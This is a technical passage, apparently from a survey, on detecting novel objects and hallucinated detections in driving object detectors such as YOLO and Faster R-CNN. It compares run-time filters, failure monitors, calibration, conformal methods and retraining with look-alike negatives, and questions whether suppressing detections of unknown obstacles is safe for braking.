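Tests of driving detectors often take novel objects from web photographs and known objects from a vehicle's camera. A filter meant to reject novel objects can then separate the two by image style. It may reject a zebra in a web photograph because the background is blurred and there is no road, but accept a zebra that appears in front of the car.

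Montoya and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The LaRD filter on YOLOv8 had an FPR95 of 69–86% when both the known and the novel objects came from everyday photographs, but only 1–8% when the known objects came from the driving dataset BDD100K. The novel objects in the driving test were also less like the known classes, so picture style may not be the only reason for the difference. Adding web photographs of ordinary cars to the test would help separate the two. If the filter rejects those cars as well, it is responding to the photograph rather than the object.

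Results from image classification are similar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its novel images from ImageNet's validation set. With the same classifier and the best of 21 filters for each set, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* was the hardest of 14 test sets, while FPR95 was 1.2% on plant photographs from another source.

*SalienDet* (2023) takes known and novel objects from the same driving dataset, KITTI or nuScenes, by treating some of the labelled classes as novel. In the first KITTI test, the detector learns only "car" and "truck", and pedestrians, cyclists, vans and trams are the unknown objects. A filter can't use a change of camera to tell the two groups apart. But the unknown objects are common road users in ordinary positions, and they probably appeared without labels in the training images, which would train the detector to ignore them. The result may not carry over to rare objects such as a mattress or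 a kangaroo.

Tests on still photographs also cannot measure how long a false detection lasts. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames. If 0.1% of them contain a hallucinated detection, that could mean 108 separate single-frame detections, which a tracker would mostly suppress, or one false pedestrian that lasts 3.6 seconds and stops the car. A test set made up entirely of novel objects cannot predict the number of false alarms per hour, because that depends on how often such objects appear on the road.

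### What a test of both failures needs

A test that covers both hallucinated detections and missed novel objects needs images with a box around every known and novel object. Few datasets are labelled this completely. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) found that COCO-Mixed, an earlier set made for this purpose, left obvious objects such as traffic cones unlabelled. The replacement, COCO-Open, has more than four times as many labelled unknown objects and excludes images in which it is unclear what counts as one object, such as a bowl of soup with pieces of vegetable and meat. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) used GraspNet-1Billion, a fully labelled dataset made for robots that pick up objects, whose tabletop scenes are much easier to label completely than street scenes.

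For a road vehicle, the test images should come from video taken with the camera the vehicle will use, with known and novel objects in the same scenes. The detector should run with the thresholds, filter and export format of the finished product. Each labelled novel object is then marked unknown, given a known name, or not reported. The evaluation should also keep separate counts of boxes that match no object and known objects that the filter rejects, because otherwise a system could score well by calling everything unknown.

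The scoring should also track each object over time. If the car needs 52 metres to stop, the test should record whether the detector boxed the object before the car came within that distance, under what label, and for how many frames. In 200 encounters with animals, for example, the detector might mark 30 animals as unknown in time, box 90 in time under a wrong label, and have no box on the other 80 when the car had to start braking.

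## Checking detections at run time

A developer can check a detector's output at run time without retraining the detector. An OoD filter computes a novelty score for each detection. If the score is above a set limit, the filter changes that detection's class name to "unknown".

The rest of the system has to keep the bounding box when the filter labels a detection "unknown". If it deletes the box, a hallucinated detection, such as a camel reported as a horse, becomes a missed novel object. Deletion would also remove real pedestrians, because a filter that accepts 95% of detections on known objects rejects one in twenty of them.

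### Where the filter attaches

The filter runs after the confidence threshold and NMS, so it scores only the detections that pass both. It also needs more information than a standard YOLO detector returns.

Some filters use the logits of all classes. Software can recover each logit from its class score p as ln(p/(1 − p)). However, YOLO26's NMS-free head returns only the highest score and its class, so a developer has to change the export to get the other scores.

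Other filters use a feature vector, a list of numbers that the network computes for an object before its class scores. Faster R-CNN computes a separate vector for each candidate region, but YOLO computes grids of numbers for the whole image. The developer therefore has to take the numbers from the cell that produced the box, or crop the grids to the box and average them.

### Scores from the class outputs

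The oldest filter score is the maximum softmax probability, where z₁ to z_C are the logits of the C classes:

softmax score = max over i of e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_C))

A low value suggests a novel object. The energy score uses the same sum without dividing by it, and here a high value suggests a novel object:

energy = −ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_C))

The two can disagree. This table compares the camel from the earlier example with a real horse half hidden by a hedge, again with invented logits:

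| Object | Logits for horse, cow, dog, person | Class score | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 2.2, 0.4, −1.4, −4.5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | −2.38 |
| Half-hidden horse | −0.2, −3.0, −4.0, −5.0 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

The softmax score correctly ranks the camel as less familiar than the real horse, because the camel also looks somewhat like a cow. Energy ranks the horse as less familiar, so any energy threshold that accepts the horse also accepts the camel. The softmax score fails on other objects, such as a mannequin, which scores high because it resembles a person and nothing else on the list.

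### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector f lies from the nearest class average:

distance = min over c of √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the average vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are independent, the formula divides each difference by that feature's spread. A difference of 0.2 then counts as two units for a feature with a spread of 0.1, but half a unit for one with a spread of 0.4.

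This works well if each class forms a single oval cloud. Horses seen from the side and from the front may form two clouds, with their average in the empty space between them. A novel object that falls into this gap would be mistaken for a very typical horse.

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance makes no assumption about shape. The filter stores feature vectors from training and measures the distance from a new vector to the k-th closest of them:

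distance = ‖f − f_(k)‖

For a small example, suppose each vector has two numbers and the filter has stored four horses, at (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3), (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2). It uses k = 2. To set the limit, the developer runs the detector on 20 other real horses and finds that 19 of them have a distance of at most 0.25, so a limit of 0.25 accepts 95%. The detector then reports four animals as horses:

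| Animal | Features | Nearest | Second nearest | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.10 | Accept |
| Camel | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.54 | Reject |
| Donkey | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.22 | Accept |
| White horse in snow | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.36 | 0.36 | Reject |

The filter correctly rejects the camel, but it wrongly accepts the donkey, a novel object, and wrongly rejects the white horse, a known one. A limit of 0.20 would reject the donkey and a limit of 0.40 would accept the white horse, but no limit does both. A real filter, with thousands of stored vectors, has the same problem.

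### Box abstraction monitors

A box monitor records the smallest and largest values of each feature during training. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), it flags an input if any feature's value falls outside its recorded range. Together, these ranges define a box in feature space, which is unrelated to the bounding boxes that YOLO draws on an image.

A single box per class can contain a lot of empty space, for example between the side views and front views of horses. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, therefore build many small boxes for each class:

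1. They run Faster R-CNN on its training images and collect the 1,024 feature values behind every detection of the class.
2. They group similar vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method. The number of groups is the number of vectors divided by a chosen density, so 60,000 "car" vectors at a density of 200 give 300 groups.
3. They draw the tightest box around each group.
4. They enlarge the boxes, starting with the vectors that lie closest outside, until 95% of the known objects are inside.

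At run time, the monitor accepts a "car" detection if its vector lies inside any "car" box. The distance in the fourth step is the sum of how far each value lies outside its range. In the horse example, one box around the four stored vectors covers 0.6 to 0.9 for the first feature and 0.2 to 0.4 for the second. The donkey's distance from the box is 0.1, the white horse's is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the camel's is 0.4. A box enlarged just enough to include the white horse also includes the donkey.

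Wu and colleagues compared BAM with VOS in 18 combinations of training data, network and test images. VOS requires retraining the detector. BAM had the lower FPR95 in 16 of the combinations. Its FPR95 ranged from 1.6% to 9.9% for detectors trained on the KITTI driving dataset and from 8.5% to 47.7% for those trained on BDD100K. The novel objects came from everyday photographs, so the change in picture style may have helped distinguish them.

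The check is fast because it only compares numbers with limits. The paper's introduction gives an overhead of 1.65%, but the time per image rose by 10.5%, from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, with 7,000 boxes for "car" and 1,000 candidate regions.

All these tests used Faster R-CNN. For YOLO, the paper only sketches a "brute-force" version with a separate monitor for each class in each grid cell. With 8,400 cells and 80 classes, that would be 672,000 monitors, and many cells would have too few examples of buses or bears to build one. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) extends the idea with a distance-based score and uses features from convolutional layers as well as the final fully connected layer.

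### Sensitivity-aware features

*SAFE* trains a small extra network to recognize unusual features. It uses convolutional layers that lie on a shortcut around a block of other layers and feed directly into batch normalization, on the premise that these layers preserve differences between inputs better than others. Batch normalization rescales values using averages from the training data. Those averages do not fit unfamiliar inputs, so the rescaled values can be unusually large. ResNet-50, a common backbone for Faster R-CNN, has four of these shortcut layers.

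For each detection, the method crops the output of these four layers to the predicted box, reduces each crop to a vector and joins the vectors. The extra three-layer network then outputs a novelty score between 0 and 1.

Training this network would normally require examples of novel objects. The method uses altered copies of the ordinary training images instead:

altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

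Here x is the image, J is the detector's loss and ε sets the strength of the change. Each pixel value moves slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The network learns to tell features of the altered objects from those of the clean ones, and in the reported experiments this ability carried over to novel objects.

With Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC, FPR95 was 20.1% on the Open Images photographs and 47.4% on the COCO ones. The choice of layers made a large difference. On Open Images, sixteen other layers chosen at random gave 66.1%, and all 60 layers together gave 26.7%. The filter still accepted an aeroplane that the detector had labelled as a truck and a car, so this method can also fail when an object closely resembles a known class.

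### How the filters performed on YOLOv10

Wu and colleagues tested seven filters on an unmodified YOLOv10 trained on Pascal VOC, with the older benchmark's Open Images photographs as novel data. *SAFE* contains results for Faster R-CNN on the same benchmark. These are the FPR95 values, so lower is better:

| Filter | YOLOv10 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 93.1% | 58.7% |
| Highest logit | 92.2% | – |
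| Mahalanobis distance | 84.6% | 96.3% |
| Maximum softmax | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| SCALE (energy after rescaling the features) | 68.0% | – |
| kNN distance | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| BAM | 53.1% | – |
| SAFE | – | 17.7–20.1% |

Even the best filter on YOLOv10 let through about half of the hallucinated detections. Known objects in the test photographs inflate all these values somewhat, but the ranking is still informative. The two filters that compare a detection with many stored examples or boxes did best, and those that depend on how high the logits are overall did worst.

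The kNN filter needs little time and memory. Wu and colleagues report that it adds 0.30 milliseconds of latency and uses 4 megabytes of memory. Their reported throughput of 3,376 predictions per second works out at 0.30 milliseconds per detection, not per image. Filtering 20 detections one after another would therefore take 6 milliseconds, over three times as long as YOLO26n needs for an image on a T4 graphics card. Processing them together would probably be faster.

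### Do the filters work worse on YOLO?

In their introduction, Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study for the claim that filters from image classification performed substantially worse on YOLO than on Faster R-CNN, but they later call that study's YOLO results "considerably superior". In the table above, only energy is clearly worse on YOLO.

The design of the class scores probably explains the energy result. YOLO trains each class score separately and pushes nearly all of them towards zero, so one logit usually dominates the sum in the energy formula. For the camel, the energy is −2.38, and the highest logit alone would give −2.20. Energy on YOLO is therefore almost the same measure as the class score, which fits the nearly identical results for energy and the highest logit. Filtering by energy has the same drawbacks as raising the confidence threshold.

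Filters that use a detector's features can't always be applied to YOLO as designed. BAM's original design depends on the separate vector that Faster R-CNN produces for each region. SAFE relies on layers that YOLOv8 lacks, because YOLOv8's shortcuts pass values on unchanged. A developer can choose other features, but the good results on Faster R-CNN are not evidence that the new version works.

The kNN filter transferred well. Wu and colleagues also counted hallucinated detections on their Near-OoD and Far-OoD sets before and after applying it to three unmodified detectors. Dividing one count by the other gives the share that passed:

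| Training data and test set | YOLOv10 | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, near | 47% | 62% | 71% |
| Pascal VOC, far | 40% | 38% | 63% |
| BDD100K, near | 52% | 51% | 62% |
| BDD100K, far | 56% | 50% | 58% |

On these sets, the filter was about as effective on YOLOv10 as on Faster R-CNN, and more effective than on RT-DETR. Across all three detectors, the filter let through between 38% and 71% of the hallucinated detections. Retraining the detector before applying the filter leaves fewer errors to remove.

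### Objects that the filter never receives

A filter cannot check an object that the detector never boxes, as with the missed pallet. If the detector boxes a share d of the novel objects and the filter rejects a share r of those boxes, the system marks only d × r of the novel objects as unknown. For example, if the detector boxes 40% of them and the filter rejects half of those boxes, the system marks 20% as unknown. A perfect filter would raise this only to 40%.

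Only a better detector can raise that limit. VOS retrains Faster R-CNN to separate known from unknown objects, but this barely changed how often the detector produced any box. For the driving model, the share of Open Images photographs with no detections fell from 59% to 54%, according to figures from Montoya and colleagues.

Lowering the confidence threshold gives the filter more boxes to check, but the extra boxes include false alarms and poorly visible known objects, many of which also have unusual features. The system would then report many "unknown" objects. The developer would also have to reset the filter's limit, because the old one was based on higher-scoring detections.

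Some monitors check whether a detector's output is plausible. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) extracts typical characteristics of objects from existing datasets. A check based on these characteristics could flag a "pedestrian" five metres tall. The method also relies less on class names when linking objects across frames, so an animal labelled "horse" in one frame and "cow" in the next can still be tracked as one object.

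### Monitors that look at the whole image

A monitor that examines the whole image does not depend on boxes, so it can in principle react to something the detector missed. Whether it does depends largely on what it is designed to detect. *YolOOD* (Zolfi, Amit and colleagues, 2022) turns YOLOv5 into a classifier that decides whether an image contains any known class. It removes the box outputs and multiplies objectness by class score in every cell. For each class, it then takes the highest product in each of the three grids and adds the three values. The highest class total is the image's score.

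An image counts as novel only if none of its objects belongs to a known class. If cars are a known class and deer are not, the monitor is correct under this definition to accept an image of a street with a parked car and a deer. Such a monitor would rarely help on a road, where a known object is nearly always in view.

#### Predicting when YOLOv8 misses a person

Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), which Zimmermann and Holzbach published in March 2026, estimates whether the detector has missed a person in an image. If it predicts a miss, the vehicle could slow down or request help from a human operator.

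The method compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from the three feature grids of YOLOv8l, the large version of YOLOv8. The other comes from DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from pictures without labels and describes each image with 768 numbers. Both networks stay frozen. A trainable part combines the YOLO grids, relates them to the DINO description, and converts each side into a vector of 64 numbers, a for YOLO and b for DINO. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

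safety score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

When the score is near 1, the vectors point in nearly the same direction, and the monitor predicts that the detector has found everyone. A low score predicts a miss. Two random vectors of this length are nearly at right angles and score near 0, so an input that either network handles badly should tend to produce a warning.

For training, Zimmermann and Holzbach ran YOLOv8l on 64,115 COCO images with people. They labelled an image "unsafe" if at least one person had no matching box with an IoU of at least 0.5, and "safe" otherwise. They held out a tenth of these images to choose a limit that wrongly rejects 5% of the safe images. The test set had another 2,693 images with 10,777 people.

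The main measure is the share of people detected in the images that the monitor accepts:

| Monitor | COCO | Bad weather | Average of six changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| kNN distance | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| DINO features alone, trained on the same labels | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On COCO, the share of missed people in accepted images fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. The kNN filter hardly helped, presumably because YOLOv8 misses many people who are small or hidden in otherwise ordinary pictures. A novelty score is unlikely to flag such pictures.

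The monitor increases recall on the accepted images by rejecting images in which the detector missed many people, without finding any additional people. In an invented example, a detector finds 643 of 1,000 people. The monitor rejects images containing 500 of the 1,000, of whom the detector had found 220. The detector had found 423 of the 500 people in the accepted images, so recall on those images is 85%, up from 64.3% on all images. The monitor's usefulness depends on how often the vehicle must slow down for rejected images, but the published tables omit the share of images rejected. The 64.3% baseline is also rather low because the detector ran at a confidence threshold of 0.5, twice the usual default.

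Most of the benefit seems to come from combining the two networks and training on actual failures. When Zimmermann and Holzbach replaced the angle with an ordinary small network that used the same features, the result was still 83.7%.

#### Changed conditions, not novel classes

The six changed conditions come from COCO-O, a collection of images that show COCO classes as cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos, or in rain, snow or fog. According to the paper's conclusion, recall is 85% on both ordinary images and "novel visual domains", but the paper's results average 34.2% across the six conditions. The kNN filter did better than KGFP on handmade objects (38.5% against 37.0%) and on sketches (32.7% against 29.5%).

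All of these tests involve people in unfamiliar conditions, and none involves an object from a novel class. The training labels work against detecting missed novel objects, because an image in which YOLOv8 finds every person but misses a fallen tree is labeled "safe". The monitor might still react to the tree if it made the two descriptions diverge, but nobody has trained or tested it to do so. Adding deer and trees to the definition of "unsafe" would help with those objects, but the monitor would still not be trained to flag missed objects of unlisted classes.

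Running DINO alongside the detector also takes time, which Zimmermann and Holzbach did not measure. They suggest checking only every few frames, which would delay the warning.

### Calibration

Calibration adjusts class scores so that they behave like probabilities. Developers measure the remaining error by sorting N detections into groups with similar scores:

calibration error = Σ over groups of (n_g/N) × |accuracy_g − average score_g|

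Here n_g is the number of detections in group g. A common correction divides each logit by a constant T, chosen on validation images. With T = 2, the camel's "horse" logit falls from 2.2 to 1.1 and its score from 0.90 to 0.75. Every other logit shrinks by the same factor, so the detections keep their order and the camel still scores above any real horse it outscored before.

A good calibration result also holds only if the mix of objects stays similar to that in the validation images. Suppose 1,000 detections in those images score 0.8 and 800 are correct. On the road, the detector makes 1,000 similar detections of known objects, 800 of them correct, but also mislabels 200 novel objects with a score of 0.8. Now only 800 of 1,200 detections are correct, or 67%, although the detector and its scores for known objects have not changed.

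### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several separately trained detectors on the same image and treats disagreement as a warning, such as when two networks label an animal a horse, one a cow and one a dog, while a fifth detects nothing. Dropout sampling is a variant that needs only one trained network, which it runs repeatedly while randomly switching off some of the network's internal values. Researchers have built a version of YOLO that does this, but Wu and colleagues point out that ensembles and their variants all need several passes per image. Five passes of YOLO26n take about 195 milliseconds on the ordinary processor in the earlier table, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than five metres in that time.

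Agreement within an ensemble does not guarantee that a detection is correct, because the members usually share the same class list and training images and can make the same mistake. For example, they may all call a camel a horse, or they may all have learned to treat traffic cones as background. Members with different training data and classes would be more likely to disagree, but they would require more labelling and produce more false warnings.

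### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does offer a mathematical guarantee. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book. For a detector, one use is to enlarge the boxes so that they usually contain the whole object:

1. The developer collects n labelled objects that the detector did not train on and has detected.
2. For each one, the developer measures how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box.
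3. The developer sorts these margins and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate.
4. At run time, the software enlarges every box by that margin.

With 99 objects and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest of their 99 margins. If that is 12 pixels, every box grows by 12 pixels on each side, and a new box will then contain its object with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds for any detector, but a poor one will need very large margins.

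The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new object must come from the same source as the 99, so that any of the 100 could equally have been the new one. The 90% is an average over all objects. If six in seven objects appear by day and one in seven at night, success rates of 95% by day and 60% at night satisfy the guarantee.

This procedure covers only detected objects. To limit missed ones, a developer can use conformal risk control to choose the confidence threshold. Let R be the average share of people missed per image on n calibration images. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

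(n × R + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 images and α = 5%, R must be at most 49/999, or about 4.9%. The expected share of people missed in a new image is then at most 5%, if that image comes from the same source as the 999. For some detectors, no usable threshold will meet this condition.

Conformal methods assume that the calibration data represents the objects the detector will meet, and novel objects violate this assumption. For example, a conformal method might return a set of possible classes, such as "horse or cow", that contains the right class 90% of the time. If the detector has no "camel" class, the set will never contain the right class for a camel. Similarly, a guarantee that the detector misses at most 5% of people does not limit how many deer it misses.

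Conformal prediction can also set the limit of an OoD filter. The software counts how many of the n calibration objects have a novelty score at least as high as the new detection's, and computes

p = (1 + count)/(n + 1)

In the horse example, the camel's distance of 0.54 is larger than that of all 20 calibration horses, so p is 1/21, or 4.8%, and a filter that rejects everything at or below 5% rejects the camel. Such a filter is guaranteed to reject at most 5% of detections on known objects from the same source, but the guarantee does not limit how many novel objects pass. If donkeys have the same features as horses, the filter will accept nearly all of them and the guarantee will still hold.

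## Retraining the detector to reject or to report novel objects

If a detector labels deer as "horse", a developer can retrain it to output either nothing or a box labelled "unknown". Both remove the wrong name, but only the "unknown" box keeps the deer visible to the rest of the system. The two options require opposite training targets at the same place in the image. Training sets the target for every class score on the deer to zero if the detector should output nothing, but sets the target for the "unknown" score close to 1 if it should report the deer.

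### Training on look-alikes as background

Wu and colleagues chose silence. Their idea is that ordinary training leaves the class scores for unfamiliar objects largely unconstrained, and that pictures of things just outside a class force the network to learn where the class ends. These pictures are the proximal negatives. The method has four steps:

1. For each known class, the developer picks categories that resemble it in looks or meaning but do not overlap with any class on the list. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, can share look-alikes. Wu and colleagues asked a large language model for suggestions.
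2. The developer collects pictures of these categories. Wu and colleagues took about 2,000 from Caltech 256, a collection of photographs that mostly show a single object. Their test images came from a different collection.
3. An open-vocabulary detector searches the pictures for known classes, and the software discards any picture in which it finds one. A pedestrian left in these pictures would teach the network that pedestrians are background.
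4. The developer adds the pictures to the original training set and continues training. For YOLOv10, this took 20 epochs on one graphics card, with a learning rate that fell from 0.01 to 0.0001.

The classification loss becomes

L = L_known + λ × L_look-alike

L_known is the usual loss on the original images. L_look-alike is the same loss on the new images, where every class score at every location has a target of zero. The factor λ sets the weight of L_look-alike. Retraining doesn't change the network's structure, so the detector runs as fast as before.

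This is a more selective version of the old advice to add images without labelled objects. Ultralytics suggests background images in general, whereas these images show things the detector is likely to get wrong.

Retraining includes the original images so that the detector keeps its known classes, but it doesn't need all of these images. In one variant, Wu and colleagues kept only the 2,000 driving images on which the original model had made the most errors. This suppressed false detections about as well as keeping the full set, with an mAP of 24.9 instead of 25.6.

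### How many false detections disappeared

The two test sets contain 1,000 pictures each, one of near and one of far novel objects. Every detection in them counts as hallucinated:

| Training data and test set | Original YOLOv10 | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with kNN filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, near | 946 | 326 | 134 |
| Pascal VOC, far | 440 | 131 | 60 |
| BDD100K, near | 701 | 133 | 80 |
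| BDD100K, far | 666 | 85 | 47 |

The 91% reduction on BDD100K that the paper's abstract credits to fine-tuning also includes the effect of the filter. Together, fine-tuning and the filter cut the total of the two counts from 1,367 to 127. Fine-tuning alone cut it to 218, a reduction of 84%, and the filter alone cut it to 734, a reduction of 46%, so fine-tuning had the larger effect. At its usual setting, the filter also rejects one in twenty detections on known objects.

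Most of the improvement came in the first epoch. Accuracy on the known classes fell at first and then largely recovered, perhaps because the network needed time to adapt to harder backgrounds. The driving model's mAP ended at 25.6, down from 26.3 for the original. Wu and colleagues also checked small and heavily overlapped objects and found no noticeable loss. However, the original model's mAP was only 2.8 on the small objects and 6.6 on the overlapped ones, so it had little accuracy to lose, as they acknowledge. For a developer worried about distant pedestrians, it would be more informative to repeat the check with a model that can detect them.

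The fixed confidence threshold of 0.25 is another reason for caution, because a model that lowers all its scores will make fewer false detections even if it has learned nothing about novel objects. mAP would not reveal this, because it depends on the order of the scores. Comparing the two models at equal pedestrian recall would show whether lower scores explain the improvement. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because on an unmodified YOLOv10, a threshold that removed 5% of the detections on known objects removed only 8% of those on novel ones.

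The scores on novel objects fell sharply. On the near set, the average score of the driving model's detections dropped from 0.46 to 0.29, just above the threshold. Many of the detections that disappeared may therefore have scores just below it. If the developer later lowers the threshold to 0.10 to find more pedestrians, some of these false detections will return.

Wu and colleagues also tracked the counts on their test sets during training, then chose one version of the model for its balance of accuracy and false detections. If the test counts influenced that choice, the published figures are slightly too favorable, but the drop is too large and comes too early for this to matter much.

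### Results on Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR

The method also works on detectors with quite different designs. For Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues froze the backbone and its feature pyramid, retrained the remaining parts, and made errors on look-alikes count ten times as much as errors on the original images. For RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, they reused the YOLO procedure. This table shows the share of hallucinated detections removed, over both test sets:

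| Detector | Training data | Fine-tuning alone | With kNN filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | BDD100K | 84% | 91% |
| YOLOv10 | Pascal VOC | 67% | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 85% | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 48% | 72% |
| RT-DETR | BDD100K | 68% | 82% |
| RT-DETR | Pascal VOC | 51% | 78% |

For all three detectors, fine-tuning removed a larger share of false detections on BDD100K than on Pascal VOC. This may be partly because Pascal VOC has several animal classes, which are hard to separate from other animals. Picture style may also contribute, as it may with OoD filters. A driving detector can cut its false detections by learning to output nothing for any picture that doesn't look like a driving scene. This shortcut doesn't work on Pascal VOC, whose known objects also appear in ordinary photographs.

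Testing the retrained driving model on web photographs of ordinary cars and on horses filmed from a car would show how much of the effect comes from picture style.

### How close the look-alikes need to be

Wu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the look-alikes, with 500 pictures each and the smaller set of 2,000 driving images. They ranked categories by their similarity to each known class according to CLIP, which places words and pictures in a common space. They then used the three most similar or the three least similar categories per class. (As mentioned earlier, the original model's counts here differ from those above.)

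| Look-alikes | Near | Far | mAP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 770 | 574 | 26.3 |
| Suggested by a language model | 219 | 93 | 25.1 |
| Most similar names | 143 | 60 | 24.6 |
| Least similar names | 226 | 108 | 25.2 |
| Most similar pictures | 233 | 89 | 25.0 |
| Least similar pictures | 239 | 132 | 25.3 |

The categories with the closest names gave the fewest false detections and the lowest accuracy on known classes, as one would expect if the network has to draw a tighter boundary around each class. Surprisingly, even the least similar categories removed about 70% of the near detections. Unless all the candidate categories were fairly similar to begin with, most of the benefit came from having negative pictures of any kind, and less from their resemblance to known classes. This also fits the explanation based on picture style.

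Replacing the Caltech 256 pictures with Objects365 pictures of the same categories reduced the near count from 170 to 118 and the far count from 63 to 55, but lowered mAP from 24.9 to 24.3.

### Correcting one known error with 100 pictures

Sometimes a developer already knows which novel object the detector misidentifies. Wu and colleagues simulated this case with horses, which their driving model reported as pedestrians. They collected about 1,000 pictures of horses, fine-tuned the model on 100 and tested it on the rest. False "pedestrian" detections fell from over 1,000 to about 300. Monkeys and cattle gave similar reductions of more than 70%.

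They also varied the number of training pictures and tested on 1,500 other pictures of horses. False detections fell by more than 60% with 64 training pictures and by more than 80% with 200. Using more than 200 brought little further improvement. This makes the method attractive as a repair, because an operator who finds in the logs that the detector keeps mistaking something for a pedestrian can collect 200 pictures of it and retrain.

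False detections on the 100 training pictures fell almost to zero, while those on the test pictures levelled off after about 15 epochs, so the network had partly memorized the training pictures. The training and test pictures also came from the same photo collection, so the experiment doesn't show how the network responds to a horse on an unlit road.

### When the ignored object is an obstacle

The objection to this method is that it can stop a car from braking when it should. Before fine-tuning, the detector drew boxes around many of those horses, so a car that brakes for pedestrians would have braked for them. Fine-tuning removes most of the boxes, which counts as a success in the test, but a car that relies on this detector alone will then drive on.

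Fontanel and colleagues had already raised this objection to treating unknown objects as background. In their example, a car whose detector was trained only on city traffic drives into the countryside and encounters a wild animal. If the detector treats the animal as background, the car may hit it. They also point out that one version of wilderness impact gives a perfect score to a detector that ignores every unknown object. Such a detector would also score perfectly on the counts above, for which Wu and colleagues name zero as the ideal.

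Suppose that a car meets 100 horses in its lane and 100 harmless look-alikes, such as life-size figures on posters. The original detector draws a box around 70 of each, and the retrained one around 20 of each:

| | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Detections counted as hallucinated | 140 | 40 |
| Posters that trigger braking | 70 | 20 |
| Horses without a box | 30 | 80 |

In an invented example, retraining cuts hallucinated detections by 71% but makes the car overlook 50 more horses. The published tests can't supply real numbers for this because their pictures have no boxes around the novel objects. The counts therefore don't show which objects lost their only detection, or whether a car would have needed to stop for them.

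The rule for choosing look-alikes makes the problem worse on a road. Pedestrians, cars, buses and bicycles are all solid, and so are most things that resemble them, such as horses, cattle, wheelchairs, trailers and farm machines. The method therefore most strongly suppresses boxes on objects that a car needs to avoid. Wu and colleagues call the resulting decision boundary "conservative", which is accurate in that the detector reports fewer objects, but for automatic braking it is more cautious to report too many.

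Their discussion of open problems covers only the remaining false detections, which they attribute to close resemblance and to misleading backgrounds and outlines. They propose more flexible or hierarchical classes, training that reduces the network's reliance on backgrounds, and more varied look-alikes. These measures would further reduce false detections but wouldn't help a car detect an obstacle it can't classify.

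#### What can be said in reply

One defence of training a detector to reject novel objects is that mislabelled boxes never gave reliable protection. By Montoya and colleagues' figures, YOLOv8 trained on BDD100K ignored about 95% of the novel objects in everyday photographs. This is a fair point about what a developer may claim, but a weaker one about accidents, because the same model reported so many horses as pedestrians that those boxes would probably have stopped some cars.

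The camera detector need not be responsible for every obstacle if the vehicle also has lidar, radar or a camera system that measures the free road surface, because a separate function can then stop the car for anything solid. The detector only has to identify people and vehicles, so that the car can predict how they will move. A horse labelled "pedestrian" gives the planner a wrong speed, and a poster labelled "pedestrian" can stop the car unnecessarily. If the obstacle function works, it is better for the detector to report nothing in both cases.

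This reply holds only if the other function works when the camera detector reports nothing. The software that combines the sensors may discard a weak lidar return unless the camera confirms it, in which case the retrained detector could cause the car to ignore the horse. A small drone or robot with one camera has no second function, so the objection still applies to it.

A developer can also choose which look-alikes to use as negatives based on whether they are hazardous. The detector can safely ignore posters, reflections in shop windows and statues behind railings, but horses and trailers should stay out of the negatives because they are hazards. Wu and colleagues did not test such a selection. The main risk is that a network trained to ignore statues may also give lower scores to people standing still.

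The missing measurement would not be hard to make, because Wu and colleagues have published their code and data, and CODA has boxes around unusual obstacles in real driving scenes. Running the original and retrained detectors on CODA, and counting how many obstacles each one boxes under any label, would show how much the method reduces obstacle detection.

### Training an "unknown" class

To report unfamiliar objects, a detector needs an output for them and examples to train it on. The training images contain such objects, but without labels. UNKAD, a method by Fontanel and colleagues, collects them from the region proposals of Faster R-CNN. It keeps proposals whose object score is more than one standard deviation above the average for labelled objects and whose IoU with every labelled box is at most 0.3. It labels these regions "unknown", trains the classifier with that extra class, and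 then repeats both steps.

Adding the extra class did not reduce accuracy on the known classes. Their mAP on Pascal VOC was 67.8, compared with 67.3 for ordinary training. But the detector found only 5.2% of the unknown objects, and only 2.8% of its "unknown" boxes matched a labelled unknown object, though some of the others may have been on real objects without labels. A softmax filter on an ordinarily trained detector found 2.5% of the unknown objects, with a precision of 4.2%. Fontanel and colleagues consider such results far from ready for real use.

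YOLOv8 and its successors have no proposal stage or objectness score, so a developer would have to get the extra boxes from another source, such as an open-vocabulary detector.

### YOLOOC: unknown objects from low class scores

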